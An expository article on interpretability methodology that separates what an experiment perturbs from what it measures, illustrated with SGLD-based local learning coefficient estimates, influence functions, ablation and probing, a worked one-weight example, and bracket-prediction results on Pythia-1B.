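# Changing the measurement versus changing the perturbation in interpretability experiments

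## What an interpretability experiment perturbs and what it measures

Interpretability is the study of what neural networks have learned and how they compute their outputs. Much of this work consists of experiments in which a researcher perturbs something, such as a network's weights, internal signals or training data, and then computes a measurement from the result, such as how badly the network now predicts text. The researcher can change the perturbation without changing the measurement, and vice versa.

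Suppose a researcher makes a thousand copies of a language model, each with small random changes to its weights, sampled so that copies that still predict ordinary text well are the most likely. She scores each copy on every token (a word or piece of a word) in a test text and averages the scores. She then scores the same copies only where the next token is a closing bracket, and the damage is much larger. The perturbation was the same both times, so the difference comes from changing the measurement.

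She has learned that these particular alterations hurt the prediction of brackets more than prediction in general. She cannot conclude from her second number that few alterations of any kind would leave bracket prediction intact, because she never looked for such alterations. She sampled her copies according to their performance on ordinary text, of which brackets are a small part. If she had sampled according to performance on brackets, she would have had different copies, some of them perhaps useless at everything else.

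Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, ran a real experiment like this one on Pythia-1B, an openly available language model with about a billion weights. They altered one part of the model at a time and scored each altered version at 5,493 positions in artificial strings of brackets, all just before a closing bracket. They recorded four measures of the damage for each version.

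### The parts of a language model and the numbers it yields

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens and outputs a probability for each possible next token. Its *weights* are the numbers that training adjusts, and they stay fixed once training ends. Its *activations* are the numbers it computes for each input.

Most current language models are transformers, which keep a list of activations for each token position, the *residual stream*, and update it layer by layer. Within a layer, *attention heads* bring in information from earlier positions, and an *MLP* (multilayer perceptron) transforms the activations at each position separately. Heads and MLPs add their outputs to the residual stream, which later components take as input. Pythia-1B has 16 layers, each with eight heads and one MLP, for a total of 144 components.

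The model's final output is a score, called a *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary. Exponentiating the logits and dividing by their total turns them into probabilities. Adding 1 to every logit would not change the probabilities, so a single logit means little on its own, and researchers often use the *logit difference* between two candidate answers. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, discuss a prompt in which John and Mary go to the store and John gives a bottle of milk to someone. The correct continuation is "Mary", and the logit difference is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". This difference equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, so a difference of 2 makes "Mary" about 7.4 times as probable as "John", regardless of the other tokens' logits.

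The *next-token loss* at a position is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of one gives a loss of zero. At the closing brackets in one of Ji and colleagues' batches, the fully trained Pythia-1B has an average loss of 1.379, about the same as if it gave the correct bracket a probability of one quarter every time.

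*KL divergence* compares two whole distributions. If the trained model gives the next token probabilities p and an altered copy gives probabilities q, the divergence is the sum over all tokens of p × log(p/q). It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. If there are only two possible tokens, and the trained model gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 while the copy gives 0.5 and 0.5, the divergence is about 0.19. Loss and KL divergence can move in opposite directions, because an alteration that makes the right token more probable lowers the loss but raises the KL divergence above zero.

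Both numbers depend on the choice of *scored tokens*, which are the token positions, or the answer tokens, whose loss or logits enter the result. The loss on a text is a sum with one term per position, so scoring only the closing brackets drops the other terms.

The choice of answer tokens can matter just as much. Ji and colleagues examined the unaltered Pythia-1B at 5,475 positions before a closing bracket. The model ranked the correct bracket first in the whole vocabulary at 59.5% of these positions, and first among the four closing brackets at 86.0%. Most of the gap comes from positions where the model preferred an opening bracket. This is usually not an error, since an opening bracket was a legal continuation at 89% of the 5,475 positions. These results come from one model and one set of strings.

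### An average over draws

Some fixed vocabulary helps from here on. The *object* is what an experiment is about and may alter: weights, activations, a representation, a circuit (a group of components that together carry out some task) or a training distribution. The *perturbation* is the change made to the object. A *draw* is one sampled perturbation, such as one altered set of weights. The *readout* is the number computed from the model, perturbed or not. Nearly every experiment then fits one line:

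result = average over draws s from P of O(s)

The perturbation P consists of the possible changes and their probabilities. O is the readout. In the opening case, s is one altered copy, and P is the rule the researcher used to draw the thousand copies. O was first the loss on all tokens and then the loss at closing brackets.

The closest published match is in *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026), a statistical treatment of experiments that intervene on a model's internals. Asiaee writes the reported score as an expectation over two stated distributions, one of inputs and one of interventions. In the shorter form above, the inputs used to score the model belong to O, and any input used to construct the perturbation belongs to P.

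One of Asiaee's examples shows why P has to include probabilities as well as a list of changes. An experimenter swaps internal values between two runs of a network, deciding at random whether to swap each one. The test is mild if each value has a 0.1 chance of being swapped and severe if the chance is 0.5. Both tests use the same score and the same set of possible swaps, but their averages measure different things because they weight those swaps differently.

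P may also put all its probability on a single draw. If a researcher removes one attention head, for example, there is only one altered model, and the average is that model's readout. Published results often combine several averages: the readout after a perturbation minus the readout before it, the rate at which an average changes as P shifts, or the covariance of two readouts over the same draws. The summary also doesn't have to be an average. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) point out that removing a training example can leave a model's average prediction almost unchanged while making retrained models disagree with one another far more. An average over draws would miss that increase in disagreement, but P and O are still as easy to identify.

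### Four families of experiment

**Posterior sampling** perturbs the weights. P is a *localized posterior*, a probability distribution over weights that favours low loss and stays near the trained weights. Researchers usually draw from it with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which adds noise to gradient descent. O is typically a loss, and its average rise over the draws gives an estimate of the *local learning coefficient*, a measure of how many directions in weight space the loss constrains near the trained weights. *Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also shifts the data distribution on which the posterior depends, and calls the rate at which the average of O responds a *susceptibility*. The bracket case is confusing because a loss can appear twice in this work, once inside P, where it determines which weights are probable, and once as O.

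**Influence** studies perturb the training data. They estimate how a readout, often the loss on one test example, would change if a given training example had more or less weight. P is the model, or the distribution of models, that the reweighted data would produce. Classical influence functions assume a single trained model for each dataset. Mlodozeniec and colleagues treat each training run as one draw from a distribution of models, since random starting weights and batches give a different model each time. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, 2025) samples models from a localized posterior instead, which avoids retraining.

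**Ablation and patching** usually perturb activations. Ablation replaces a component's output with zero, an average or another fixed value, while patching replaces it with the component's output on another input. Heimersheim and Nanda describe running a model on a prompt about where the Louvre is, saving some of its activations, and inserting them into a run on the same prompt about the Colosseum, to see how far the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris". P specifies which component changes and what replaces it, and O might be the logit difference between "Rome" and "Paris". Researchers can also ablate a component by editing its weights, in which case the object perturbed is the weights. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) distinguishes patching, which alters one computation, from weight edits, which alter the parameters behind every computation.

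**Probing** trains a small model, called a probe, to predict a property from a network's activations. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), probing flourished between 2016 and 2019, when researchers tested whether they could recover properties such as syntactic category or sentence length from a layer's activations. O is the probe's score on examples it wasn't trained on.

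A plain probe doesn't perturb the language model, so P puts all its probability on the unaltered model. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) separates two questions: whether A correlates with B, and whether changing A changes B. A probe's score is evidence about the first. Ji and colleagues accordingly use probes to test whether a network represents a quantity and interventions to test whether the network uses it. Their data show that both are needed, since a probe could recover the nesting depth of brackets quite well from Pythia-1B's activations before the model was trained.

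### What the literature calls the readout

*What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) uses the term "readout", but most papers use another word. In posterior sampling the usual term is *observable*, which comes from statistical physics. Baker and colleagues define an observable as a function on the space of weights. In *Patterning* (2026), the system is the posterior over weights, the perturbation is a shift in the data distribution, and the observables are functions that probe the model's structure.

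Influence papers often refer to a *query*, which is strictly the example whose loss the researcher tracks. The loss on that example is the readout. Kreer and colleagues use "observable" for the general function and "query" for the example. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) likewise uses the loss on a "target query" as the readout when it compares two versions of a training example under the same localized posterior.

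Other influence papers use the term *measurement function* for a map from a trained model to one or more numbers. *MAGIC* (2025), a paper on predicting how a change in training data alters a model's behaviour, uses this term and also "model output function", which means the map from a dataset to the measured number. This map includes both training and measurement, so two model output functions may differ because of either step.

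Patching and ablation papers say *metric*. Logit difference, accuracy and KL divergence are all metrics in this sense.

*Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) places itself and the work on susceptibilities in a common programme of perturbing a system and inferring its structure from the response, but the two differ in both what they perturb and what they measure. The susceptibility experiments shift the data distribution and average over a posterior, whereas the experiments in that paper perturb the optimiser, the procedure that updates the weights, and observe what the network does as actual training continues. If the two approaches disagreed about a model, the disagreement alone would not show whether the change in perturbation or the change in measurement was responsible.

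Papers usually leave the distinction between P and O implicit. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, a study of ablation in image models, observe that an intervention's outcome depends on the replacement value, the metric and the reference distribution, and that researchers often leave these choices unstated. When an ablation inserts an average, the replacement value and the data used to compute it are part of P, while the metric is O. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that researchers can easily treat the metric as an afterthought, though the choice can change how they interpret a patching result.

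Kadu and colleagues are among the exceptions. They show that the internal states an experiment produces determine which explanations it can tell apart, before anyone computes a readout. For example, if patching one head moves a logit difference by 0.5, we might want to know whether that head would still contribute 0.5 if an earlier head changed too. Patching one place at a time generally cannot answer this, and a better metric would not help, because the experiment never produces the states on which the answer depends.

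Ji and colleagues also explicitly set out to distinguish a change in the observable from a change in the distribution over perturbations. They score extra observables on their existing draws. In a separate run, they replace the original loss in the posterior with one of those observables, a KL divergence computed only among closing brackets. However, they write in the caption of their table of sensitivity checks that this run "changes the readout". A reader relying on the caption alone would wrongly assume that the draws stayed the same.

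## How to tell whether a change affects only the measurement

Four steps are enough to classify most changes to an experiment, including the run that Ji and colleagues mislabel in their caption.

1. Write down P and O for the experiment before the change and after it.
2. Ask whether any draw, or the probability of any draw, would differ after the change.
3. Ask whether the readout feeds back into P because it is also the sampling loss, the training loss or the objective of a search.
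4. Confirm the answer by comparing the saved draws, or the seeds and settings that reproduce them.

A change affects only the measurement if every draw and every probability in the perturbation P stays the same. If any of these differ while the measurement O stays the same, the change affects only the perturbation. If both P and O differ, comparing the old result with the new one cannot show how much each contributed.

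### Writing down P and O

Labels in papers and code don't reliably show whether a setting belongs to the measurement or the perturbation. For example, posterior sampling has two settings that look like tuning parameters. The inverse temperature controls how strongly a high loss lowers a draw's probability, and the localization strength controls how strongly the distribution favours weights near the trained ones. Kreer and colleagues note that both are part of the definition of the posterior, so they belong to P.

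In circuit studies, too, a perturbation change can look like a measurement change. To test a proposed circuit, researchers usually ablate everything outside it and measure how much of the behaviour remains. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) distinguishes source-level evaluation, which keeps every outgoing connection of the chosen components, from edge-level evaluation, which keeps only the connections that the discovery algorithm selected. Source-level evaluation leaves more of the network intact, so switching between the two changes the perturbation, even though both are called "evaluation".

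The formula for an observable can contain part of the perturbation. Baker and colleagues study one attention head at a time. Their observable is the rise in loss multiplied by a factor that is zero unless all weights outside the head keep their trained values. Formally, moving to another head changes only the observable. But almost no draw from a posterior over all the weights would leave every weight outside the head at its trained value, so nobody could compute the new observable from such draws. It is safer to count the choice of head as part of the perturbation.

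### Asking whether the draws or their probabilities differ

A change can affect P even if it leaves every altered model the same. In one experiment, Ji and colleagues ran SGLD on each of Pythia-1B's 144 components, making 160 updates per chain and treating the model after each update as a draw. They compared the average over all the updates with the average over the last 60. Switching to the shorter average is a perturbation change because it gives the models from the first 100 updates a probability of zero, even though it needs no new model or loss. Among estimates above 0.1, the median ratio of the shorter average to the longer one was 1.89, but the ranking of components barely changed. Reweighting saved draws deliberately changes P in the same way.

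Conversely, the draws can differ while P stays the same. The simplest case is running the same sampler with a new seed. Ji and colleagues also used a sampler that proposes random jumps and accepts or rejects each one so as to preserve a stated target distribution. The jump size is not part of P, so making the jumps smaller gave different draws from the same distribution, and all 36 estimates agreed with the originals to within three standard errors. The radius, which sets how widely the draws spread around the trained weights, is part of P, and doubling it raised the median estimate about fourfold.

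This distinction is less clear for SGLD, which has no accept-or-reject step and may never reach the distribution it is meant to sample. In Ji and colleagues' tests, raising the step size tenfold moved the typical end point of a chain from about 3 to about 7 times the usual size of a weight. Anyone using SGLD should therefore record the step size and the number of updates as part of P.

### Asking whether the readout feeds back into the perturbation

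There is feedback whenever the procedure that produces the draws uses the readout. P is then a function of O, so changing the readout also changes the perturbation. In code, the check is whether the readout's gradient updates the weights, or the readout is used to decide which samples to accept or which components to keep.

The standard LLC estimate has feedback built in. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define it as

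nβ × (average loss over the draws − loss at the trained weights),

where n is the number of training examples and β is the inverse temperature. They draw weights with probability proportional to

exp(−nβ × loss − (γ/2) × squared distance from the trained weights),

where γ is the localization strength. The same loss appears in both expressions. To save computation, they also record as the readout the very loss values that SGLD computes to find its next step. Suppose a researcher edits this loss function to skip some tokens, meaning only to score fewer of them. She will change every later draw as well.

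Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, deliberately change both the perturbation and the measurement. To measure how a head relates to a particular kind of text, they use that text for both the SGLD updates and the average loss. In a small transformer, two heads that continue repeated patterns had nearly identical estimates on the general training text, but one had a significantly higher estimate on computer code. This result is legitimate because the coefficient's definition requires both replacements, but it does not show whether the gap would remain if code had replaced the general text in only the updates or only the loss.

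Feedback is easy to avoid when the scoring is separate from the sampling. Kreer and colleagues run their query examples through each sampled model in a forward pass that plays no part in the SGLD update, so they can add a query without changing the draws.

Even a constant factor in the loss can change which weights are sampled. In their SGLD runs, Ji and colleagues used a loss that counts only closing brackets but divides the total by the number of all positions. Closing brackets fill about 34% of the positions in their strings with four bracket types, so this loss is about a third of the average loss per closing bracket. Because the sampler uses this loss, errors on closing brackets count about a third as much against a draw, while the pull towards the trained weights stays the same. If the loss were used only for measurement, the factor would just change the units.

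Changing which tokens a training loss covers is a perturbation change, because the loss affects what the model learns. *Improving Multilingual Math Reasoning for African Languages* (2025) describes two versions of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct trained further on the same 30,000 synthetic examples. One training loss covered all the tokens, and the other left out the prompts. The average test score was 39.4 when the loss included the prompts and 38.7 when it didn't. The change could accurately be described as "scoring fewer tokens", but it produced a different model, and both models took the same tests. The gap of 0.7 between two training runs is only weak evidence that leaving out the prompts does harm.

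A token left out of the loss is still in the text the model reads. *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining* (2026) corrupted training text by replacing some tokens with predictable ones. Removing the loss at those positions undid none of the damage, because the model still read the corrupted tokens when predicting later ones. Keeping the loss and marking the tokens as unreliable in the input undid about 40% of it. The description of O should therefore list the input text and the scored tokens separately, because deleting a token from a test text and leaving it out of the score are different changes to the readout.

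Changing the metric can also change the perturbation when the metric determines which components are ablated. Automated circuit discovery keeps or discards components according to their effect on a chosen metric. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites work by Méloux and colleagues on the task in which a model must work out whether John or Mary receives something. Searches using different combinations of metric and corruption method found different incomplete sets of attention heads, and none recovered the whole known circuit. If a researcher discovers a new circuit with each metric and then ablates everything outside it, she ablates different components each time. Scoring one fixed circuit with several metrics would change only the measurement.

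### Comparing the saved draws

Two runs with the same seed can still draw different weights. Ji and colleagues ran pairs of SGLD chains with identical random noise, one with the loss gradient and one without. For the whole of Pythia-1B at the end of training, the average loss at closing brackets was 10.56 with the gradient and 11.59 without. The same noise led to different weights because the rest of the update differed.

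The direct check is to compare the saved weights or their checksums. This is resource-intensive for billion-parameter models, but it is often enough to compute the *old* readout in the *new* run and compare it draw by draw with the old run's values. In one of their analyses, Ji and colleagues rebuilt sampled weights from the sequence of random numbers and the record of accepted jumps. They then recomputed the KL divergence of each rebuilt model, which differed from the stored value by at most about 5 × 10⁻⁹. A match that close on several draws makes a hidden change unlikely.

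A mismatch may only mean that the two runs used different random numbers. This can happen by accident if the new readout picks its test texts with the same random number generator as the sampler. When there is a mismatch, the researcher should compare the old readout's average in the two runs, allowing for sampling error. Similar averages are consistent with an unchanged P but do not prove it, since different distributions can have the same average.

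### An example with one weight

Consider a model with a single weight w, whose trained value is 0. Its tokens fall into two equally common classes. The loss on class A is w²/2, and the loss on class B is 99w²/2. The full loss L is their mean, 25w².

We draw w with density proportional to exp(−100 × sampling loss − w²/2), where the last term keeps the draws near the trained value. We then report 100 times the average scored loss. The sampling loss and the scored loss can each be either L or A, which makes four experiments.

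If we draw by L, the exponent is −(2500w² + w²/2), which equals −5001w²/2. A normal distribution with mean 0 and variance v has density proportional to exp(−w²/(2v)), so the variance is 1/5001. If we draw by A, the exponent is −(50w² + w²/2), which equals −101w²/2, and the variance is 1/101.

The mean is zero, so the average of w² is the variance. Scoring L therefore gives 100 × 25 = 2500 times the variance, and scoring A gives 100 × 1/2 = 50 times the variance.

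| | Score L | Score A |
|---|---|---|
| **Draw by L** | 2500/5001 = 0.500 | 50/5001 = 0.010 |
| **Draw by A** | 2500/101 = 24.8 | 50/101 = 0.495 |

Going from 0.500 to 0.010 changes only the readout, because both numbers come from the same draws. Going from 0.010 to 0.495 changes the perturbation, because the score is A both times. If someone edits a loss function used for both the perturbation and the readout, the result goes straight from 0.500 to 0.495. She might conclude that switching to A made almost no difference, although each of the two changes alters the result about fiftyfold.

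A does constrain w, although the readout-only comparison seems to suggest that it barely does. B contributes 4950 of the 5001 in the first exponent, A contributes 50, and the pull towards the trained value contributes 1. B already holds w so close to zero, typically within about 0.014, that the loss on A can barely rise. If we redraw by A, w spreads about seven times as far before the loss on A stops it. Without any loss, the variance would be 1, so A alone reduces it about a hundredfold.

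For quadratic losses like these, Ji and colleagues give a formula that explains why 0.500 and 0.495 are so close. When the same loss does the drawing and the scoring, each independent direction in weight space contributes

½ × aμ/(aμ + γ),

where a is the multiplier on the loss (here 100), μ is the loss's curvature in that direction (50 for L and 1 for A), and γ is the localization strength (here 1). The result is always between zero and one half, and it approaches one half once the loss outweighs the localization. Both L and A are well past that point, so both estimates come close to counting one constrained direction.

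The formula does not cover the other two cells. The 24.8 is about fifty times the most that one direction can contribute, so it clearly isn't an estimate of the LLC. The 0.010 isn't one either, but it is easier to mistake for one. More data would not fix it. If we raise the multiplier from 100 to 10,000, both in the density and in the reported number, A scores 0.500 on its own draws but still 0.010 on L's.

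Re-scoring doesn't always underestimate the constraint. Suppose B depended on some other weight and had no effect on w. Only A's half share of L would then constrain w, the variance would be 1/51, and re-scoring A would give 50/51, or 0.980. Redrawing by A would still give 0.495. No general correction can convert a re-scored number into a redrawn one without information about how the other tokens constrain the same weights.

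We can't tell from the example how large the gap is in a real model, where the loss isn't exactly quadratic and different tokens share weights in complicated ways. We can't tell from Ji and colleagues' run with the mislabelled caption either. When they replaced the full KL divergence with the KL divergence among closing brackets, the median estimate across 18 components fell to 0.683 of its original value on artificial strings and to 0.0006 on natural text. But the new loss entered both the posterior and the estimate, so the comparison corresponds to going from 0.500 to 0.495 in the example, and we don't know how much of each drop came from the change to the posterior and how much from the change to the estimate.

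### What a readout-only change can establish

Changing only the readout can show which outputs a given perturbation affects, because a difference between two scores computed from the same altered models can't come from the models. In the example, drawing perturbations by L and scoring B gives 0.990. Averaging this with A's 0.010 gives the 0.500 for L, so 99% of the damage from these perturbations falls on B.

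Some skills, called "emergent abilities", seem to appear suddenly as language models improve. Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that the jumps come from metrics such as accuracy, which marks each answer right or wrong. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tests this by re-scoring models saved at different points in training. On two multiple-choice tests, it replaces accuracy with the probability of the correct answer and with the Brier score, which is based on squared errors in the predicted probabilities. All three metrics began to improve only once the training loss fell below a certain level. Because the models were the same under every metric, accuracy's all-or-nothing scoring cannot explain the threshold on these tests.

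Barez and colleagues report that some other claimed jumps do disappear under a different metric. They consider it an open question which of the rest reflect real changes in a model's internal mechanisms. Re-scoring the models' ordinary outputs alone cannot answer this. Ji and colleagues point out that two networks can produce identical outputs and still respond differently when someone intervenes on their internals.

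A readout-only change also can't establish how the model would be constrained if only the chosen outputs mattered. In the example, the question is how far w could move if B didn't matter. The draws by L contain very little information about this, because they hardly ever include the values of w that B rules out. Answering the question requires new draws, or at least reweighting old draws that cover those values well enough.

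One could reply that re-scoring often answers the right question. A language model is trained to predict everything in its training data, so we learn little about the trained model from weights that preserve its bracket predictions and ruin the rest, like many of the draws behind the 24.8. Baker and colleagues deliberately draw weights according to the loss on the full data and then look at individual tokens. Among changes that barely affect the overall loss, some make a particular token more probable and others make it less so, and they want to relate this pattern to each head. If they drew weights by the loss on that token alone, they would no longer be measuring the pattern among changes that barely affect the overall loss.

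In influence studies, the mathematics can require using the same posterior draws for every query. Kreer and colleagues show that a training example's influence on the average of a readout is minus the covariance between that readout and the example's loss, taken over a posterior based on the full training loss. Sampling from a posterior based on the query's loss would instead measure how a different posterior responds. Using the same draws also lets them compare all pairs of tokens in a set of texts at once. In Pythia-2.8B, they found strong correlations between the losses on words and their translations, such as "She" and "elle".

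This reply is correct for most uses of re-scoring, but it doesn't support the stronger conclusion that bracket prediction requires little from the weights.

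## Sampling nearby weights and re-scoring the samples

To say how tightly bracket prediction constrains the weights, we need to know how many nearby settings of the weights would do almost as well. Singular learning theory, the statistics of models in which many different weights compute the same function, offers a way to measure this. Lau and colleagues consider the set of nearby weights whose loss exceeds the trained model's by less than a small tolerance. As the tolerance shrinks, the volume of this set shrinks roughly in proportion to the tolerance raised to a power, called the local learning coefficient (LLC).

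If the loss is w₁² + w₂², for example, halving the tolerance halves the area of low loss, so the LLC is 1. If the loss is w₁²w₂⁴, halving the tolerance removes only about 16% of the area, and the LLC is 1/4. A loss that rises quadratically in d directions and stays flat in the others has an LLC of d/2, so each constrained direction adds one half.

### The posterior, the sampler and the estimate

Nobody can measure this volume directly in a network with millions of weights, so Lau and colleagues estimate the LLC by sampling weights from the localized posterior. Instead of a hard boundary around the trained weights, this posterior has a pull towards them that strengthens with distance. They set β to 1/log n because the theory shows that, with this value, nβ times the average rise in loss approximates the LLC. With 5,475 examples, nβ is 636.

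SGLD produces approximate draws from this distribution by repeating the update

change in w = −(η/2) × [nβ ∇L(w) + γ(w − w*)] + √η × noise,

where w* stands for the trained weights, L is the average loss on the n examples, η is the step size and the noise is a separate standard normal number for every weight. The gradient ∇L pushes the weights towards a lower loss, the γ term pulls them back to their trained values, and the noise spreads them out. A small batch of examples is enough to estimate the gradient, so an update costs about as much as a step of ordinary training. The LLC estimate uses the same L to score the draws.

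Lau and colleagues checked the estimates on deep linear networks, which have many layers but no nonlinear steps, because theory gives their exact coefficients. The estimates were accurate for networks with up to 100 million weights. No exact values exist for the image models they also studied, so they compared only estimates made under the same settings for those models.

### Refining the coefficient by component and by data

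Wang and colleagues refine the LLC in two ways, which can be combined. The weight-refined version moves only the weights of one component, such as an attention head, and keeps the rest at their trained values by discarding the part of each SGLD update that would move them. The data-refined version replaces the training text with another kind of text, both in the updates and in the average loss.

| Estimate | Weights that move | Text in the updates | Text in the average | Change from the LLC |
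|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLC | all | training text | training text | none |
| Weight-refined | one component | training text | training text | perturbation |
| Data-refined | all | new text | new text | perturbation and readout |
| Weight- and data-refined | one component | new text | new text | perturbation and readout |

Wang and colleagues tracked the weight-refined coefficient of every head while training a small transformer with two layers of eight heads and no MLPs. Grouping the heads by the shape of their curves reproduced the types already assigned from their behaviour, such as heads that attend to the previous token and induction heads, which continue repeated patterns. In the second layer, heads with a high final coefficient tended to have memorised many common token sequences, while those with a low one tended to follow simple rules, such as repeating a pattern or matching brackets.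 Because the loss was the same for every head and only the choice of which weights to vary changed, the differences in coefficient show that this loss constrains some heads more tightly than others.

When code was the new text, randomly changing the second-layer heads that memorize token sequences raised the loss much less than randomly changing the induction heads. Wang and colleagues then ablated each of the two induction heads, whose estimated coefficients differ on code, and looked at the tokens whose loss rose most. For the head with the higher coefficient, the affected patterns more often included punctuation and special characters. This supports the claim that the head specializes in code, but the ablations can't separate the two uses of code in the estimate.

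When Wang and colleagues switched to other datasets, they also raised nβ from 23 to 30. For most of these datasets, the coefficient of the whole model followed nearly the same curve through training as on the original text, shifted up or down. Some of the turning points also moved slightly, and they think the change in nβ is a more likely cause of this than the data.

The weight-refined coefficients of the parts also don't add up to the coefficient of the whole. If the loss is (u + v)², moving u alone gives an LLC of 1/2, and so does moving v alone. Moving both together still gives 1/2, because a change in one can cancel a change in the other. Ji and colleagues found a smaller gap in Pythia-1B. On artificial bracket strings, the separate estimates for the eight first-layer heads summed to 4.14, while moving all eight together gave 3.90.

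### Trained weights that don't minimise the new loss

The estimate assumes that the trained weights are at a local minimum of the loss. Wang and colleagues note that they have no clear way to verify this, and that it is unlikely to hold in the middle of training. Measuring the loss on different text makes the assumption more doubtful, because training on general text doesn't necessarily minimise the loss on code.

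In the one-weight example, suppose the loss on class A is lowest at w = 0.2 instead of w = 0, while the trained value is still 0. If we both sample and score with the loss on A, the samples gather around w = 0.198, where that loss is lower than at the trained value. The estimate falls from 0.495 to −1.5, which must be wrong because a true LLC is never negative.

Ji and colleagues ran into this problem when they applied SGLD to Pythia-1B with the usual settings and a loss on closing brackets. Pythia-1B was trained to continue text in general, and the sampler in effect fine-tuned it to close brackets. The samples' average loss fell below the trained model's loss, and at least 21 of 24 estimates were negative. At the smaller of two step sizes, the median estimates were −172 and −544 for two values of nβ.

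To fix this, they replaced the loss with the KL divergence from the trained model's own predictions, which is zero at the trained weights and can't be lower anywhere else. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) also uses KL divergence, to measure a local volume from a few samples and without the γ term. The drawback is that, unlike the loss, KL divergence measures how tightly the model's current predictions constrain the weights, whether or not those predictions are correct.

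### The same displacements scored at two sets of positions

Ji and colleagues made their main measurements by moving each component's weights along 128 random directions, rather than by using SGLD. They moved the weights both forwards and backwards along each direction, by eight different distances. The unit of distance was the typical (root-mean-square) size of the weights in each matrix, so a radius of 0.1 moves a typical weight by a tenth of that size. They did this for 33 components at all 154 saved points in Pythia-1B's training, or 5,082 combinations.

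For every altered model, the KL divergence was recorded both at the 5,475 positions before a closing bracket and at all 11,334 positions with a next token. The weight displacements were chosen without using any loss, so switching between the two sets of positions changes only the measurement.

They then restricted the draws to a region in which the model's predictions stay almost the same. A displacement belongs to the region if it meets four conditions:

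- the KL divergence is at most 0.02
- the loss changes by at most 0.1
- accuracy changes by at most 0.02
- no weight matrix moves by more than half its typical size.

The first three conditions must hold both at closing brackets and at all positions, and also at half and a quarter of the displacement.

This restriction makes both readouts part of the perturbation, because they now determine which draws are kept. At a radius of 0.025, this makes almost no difference, since all 256 draws passed in 99.96% of the combinations. At 0.2, all of them passed in only 52%, and at 0.4 in only 18%. A researcher who applied the conditions only at closing brackets might therefore keep different draws at the larger radii, even if she still reported the same KL divergence.

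The all-position conditions can be stricter than the closing-bracket ones. In a related experiment, Ji and colleagues slightly scaled the outputs of pairs of components and measured about 3.4 million altered models. The largest KL divergence was 0.0135 over all positions and 0.0101 at closing brackets.

The separate SGLD sweep of all 144 components is different because the loss that drives its sampler is restricted to closing brackets, so scoring all positions in that code would change every update. We also can't treat the sweep and the random displacements as two readouts of one experiment, because the sweep uses the loss on the correct bracket instead of KL divergence and its draws lie much further from the trained weights.

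### Splitting the damage on shared draws

Because the KL divergence is lowest at the trained weights, it rises at first like a parabola. Averaged over random directions and both signs, it is approximately

r²A + r⁴B,

where r is the radius, A is half the sum of the curvatures in all directions, and B measures the first departure from the parabola. The r³ term disappears because its value for a forward displacement cancels its value for the matching backward one.

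For each displacement, Ji and colleagues computed both the actual KL divergence and the value a perfect parabola would give. Because both values use the same displacements, the difference between them can't come from different random draws. They isolated B, the coefficient of the r⁴ term, by taking the average KL divergence at radius r and subtracting four times the average at radius r/2 along the same directions. This cancels the parabola's contribution exactly, leaving three quarters of r⁴B.

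The median gap between the actual average and the parabola was 0.04% at a radius of 0.025, 0.65% at 0.1 and 2.5% at 0.2. It reached almost 10% at 0.4, where many draws had left the region where predictions are preserved. Within that region, curvature therefore accounts for almost all the damage from random displacements.

### How far SGLD moves the weights

Each SGLD update adds noise to every weight, with variance equal to the step size η. If the other two terms are weak, a weight's movement over 160 updates with a step size of 0.000025 has a standard deviation of √(160 × 0.000025), or about 0.063. By this calculation, the median movement across all of Pythia-1B's components and training checkpoints is 2.6 times the typical size of a weight.

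Ji and colleagues also measured the movement directly, for five components and the full model at four checkpoints. At the end of a chain, the median displacement was 4.8 times the typical weight. None of the 48 chains ended in the region of preserved predictions. In a typical update, the loss gradient's contribution was about a hundred-thousandth the size of the noise. The gradient still had some cumulative effect, because the full model's draws had a lower loss with it than without it. But even with the gradient, these draws had lost nearly all of the model's ability to predict closing brackets. Their average loss there was 10.56, close to the 10.83 of a model that gives all 50,304 tokens in the vocabulary equal probability.

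When the draws are this badly damaged, the estimate can follow the trained model's own loss instead of the shape of the loss around it. The estimate is nβ times the amount by which the draws' average loss exceeds the trained model's loss. If the draws' average loss stays about the same throughout training, the estimate rises whenever the trained model's loss falls. For the full model, Ji and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.99 between the estimate and the negative of the trained model's loss across the 154 checkpoints. Assuming the same average loss for the draws at every checkpoint accounted for 86% of the variation in the estimate on strings with two bracket types and 92% on strings with four. After the first 2,000 training steps, it accounted for only 18% and 49%, so later estimates also reflect something other than the trained model's loss.

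For single components, the SGLD estimate seems to also reflect how the loss behaves far from the trained weights. After controlling for the trained model's loss, the size of the weights, the training step and A (the curvature), the median rank correlation between B and the SGLD estimate over training was 0.50. The corresponding correlation for A was −0.07. The sweep and the small displacements therefore describe different properties of a component, even though both methods produce a number called an LLC estimate.

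The chains had also not settled, so the result depends on when the researcher stops them. In 90.5% of the single-component runs that Ji and colleagues checked on strings with four bracket types, the loss was higher in the second half of the last 60 updates than in the first half.

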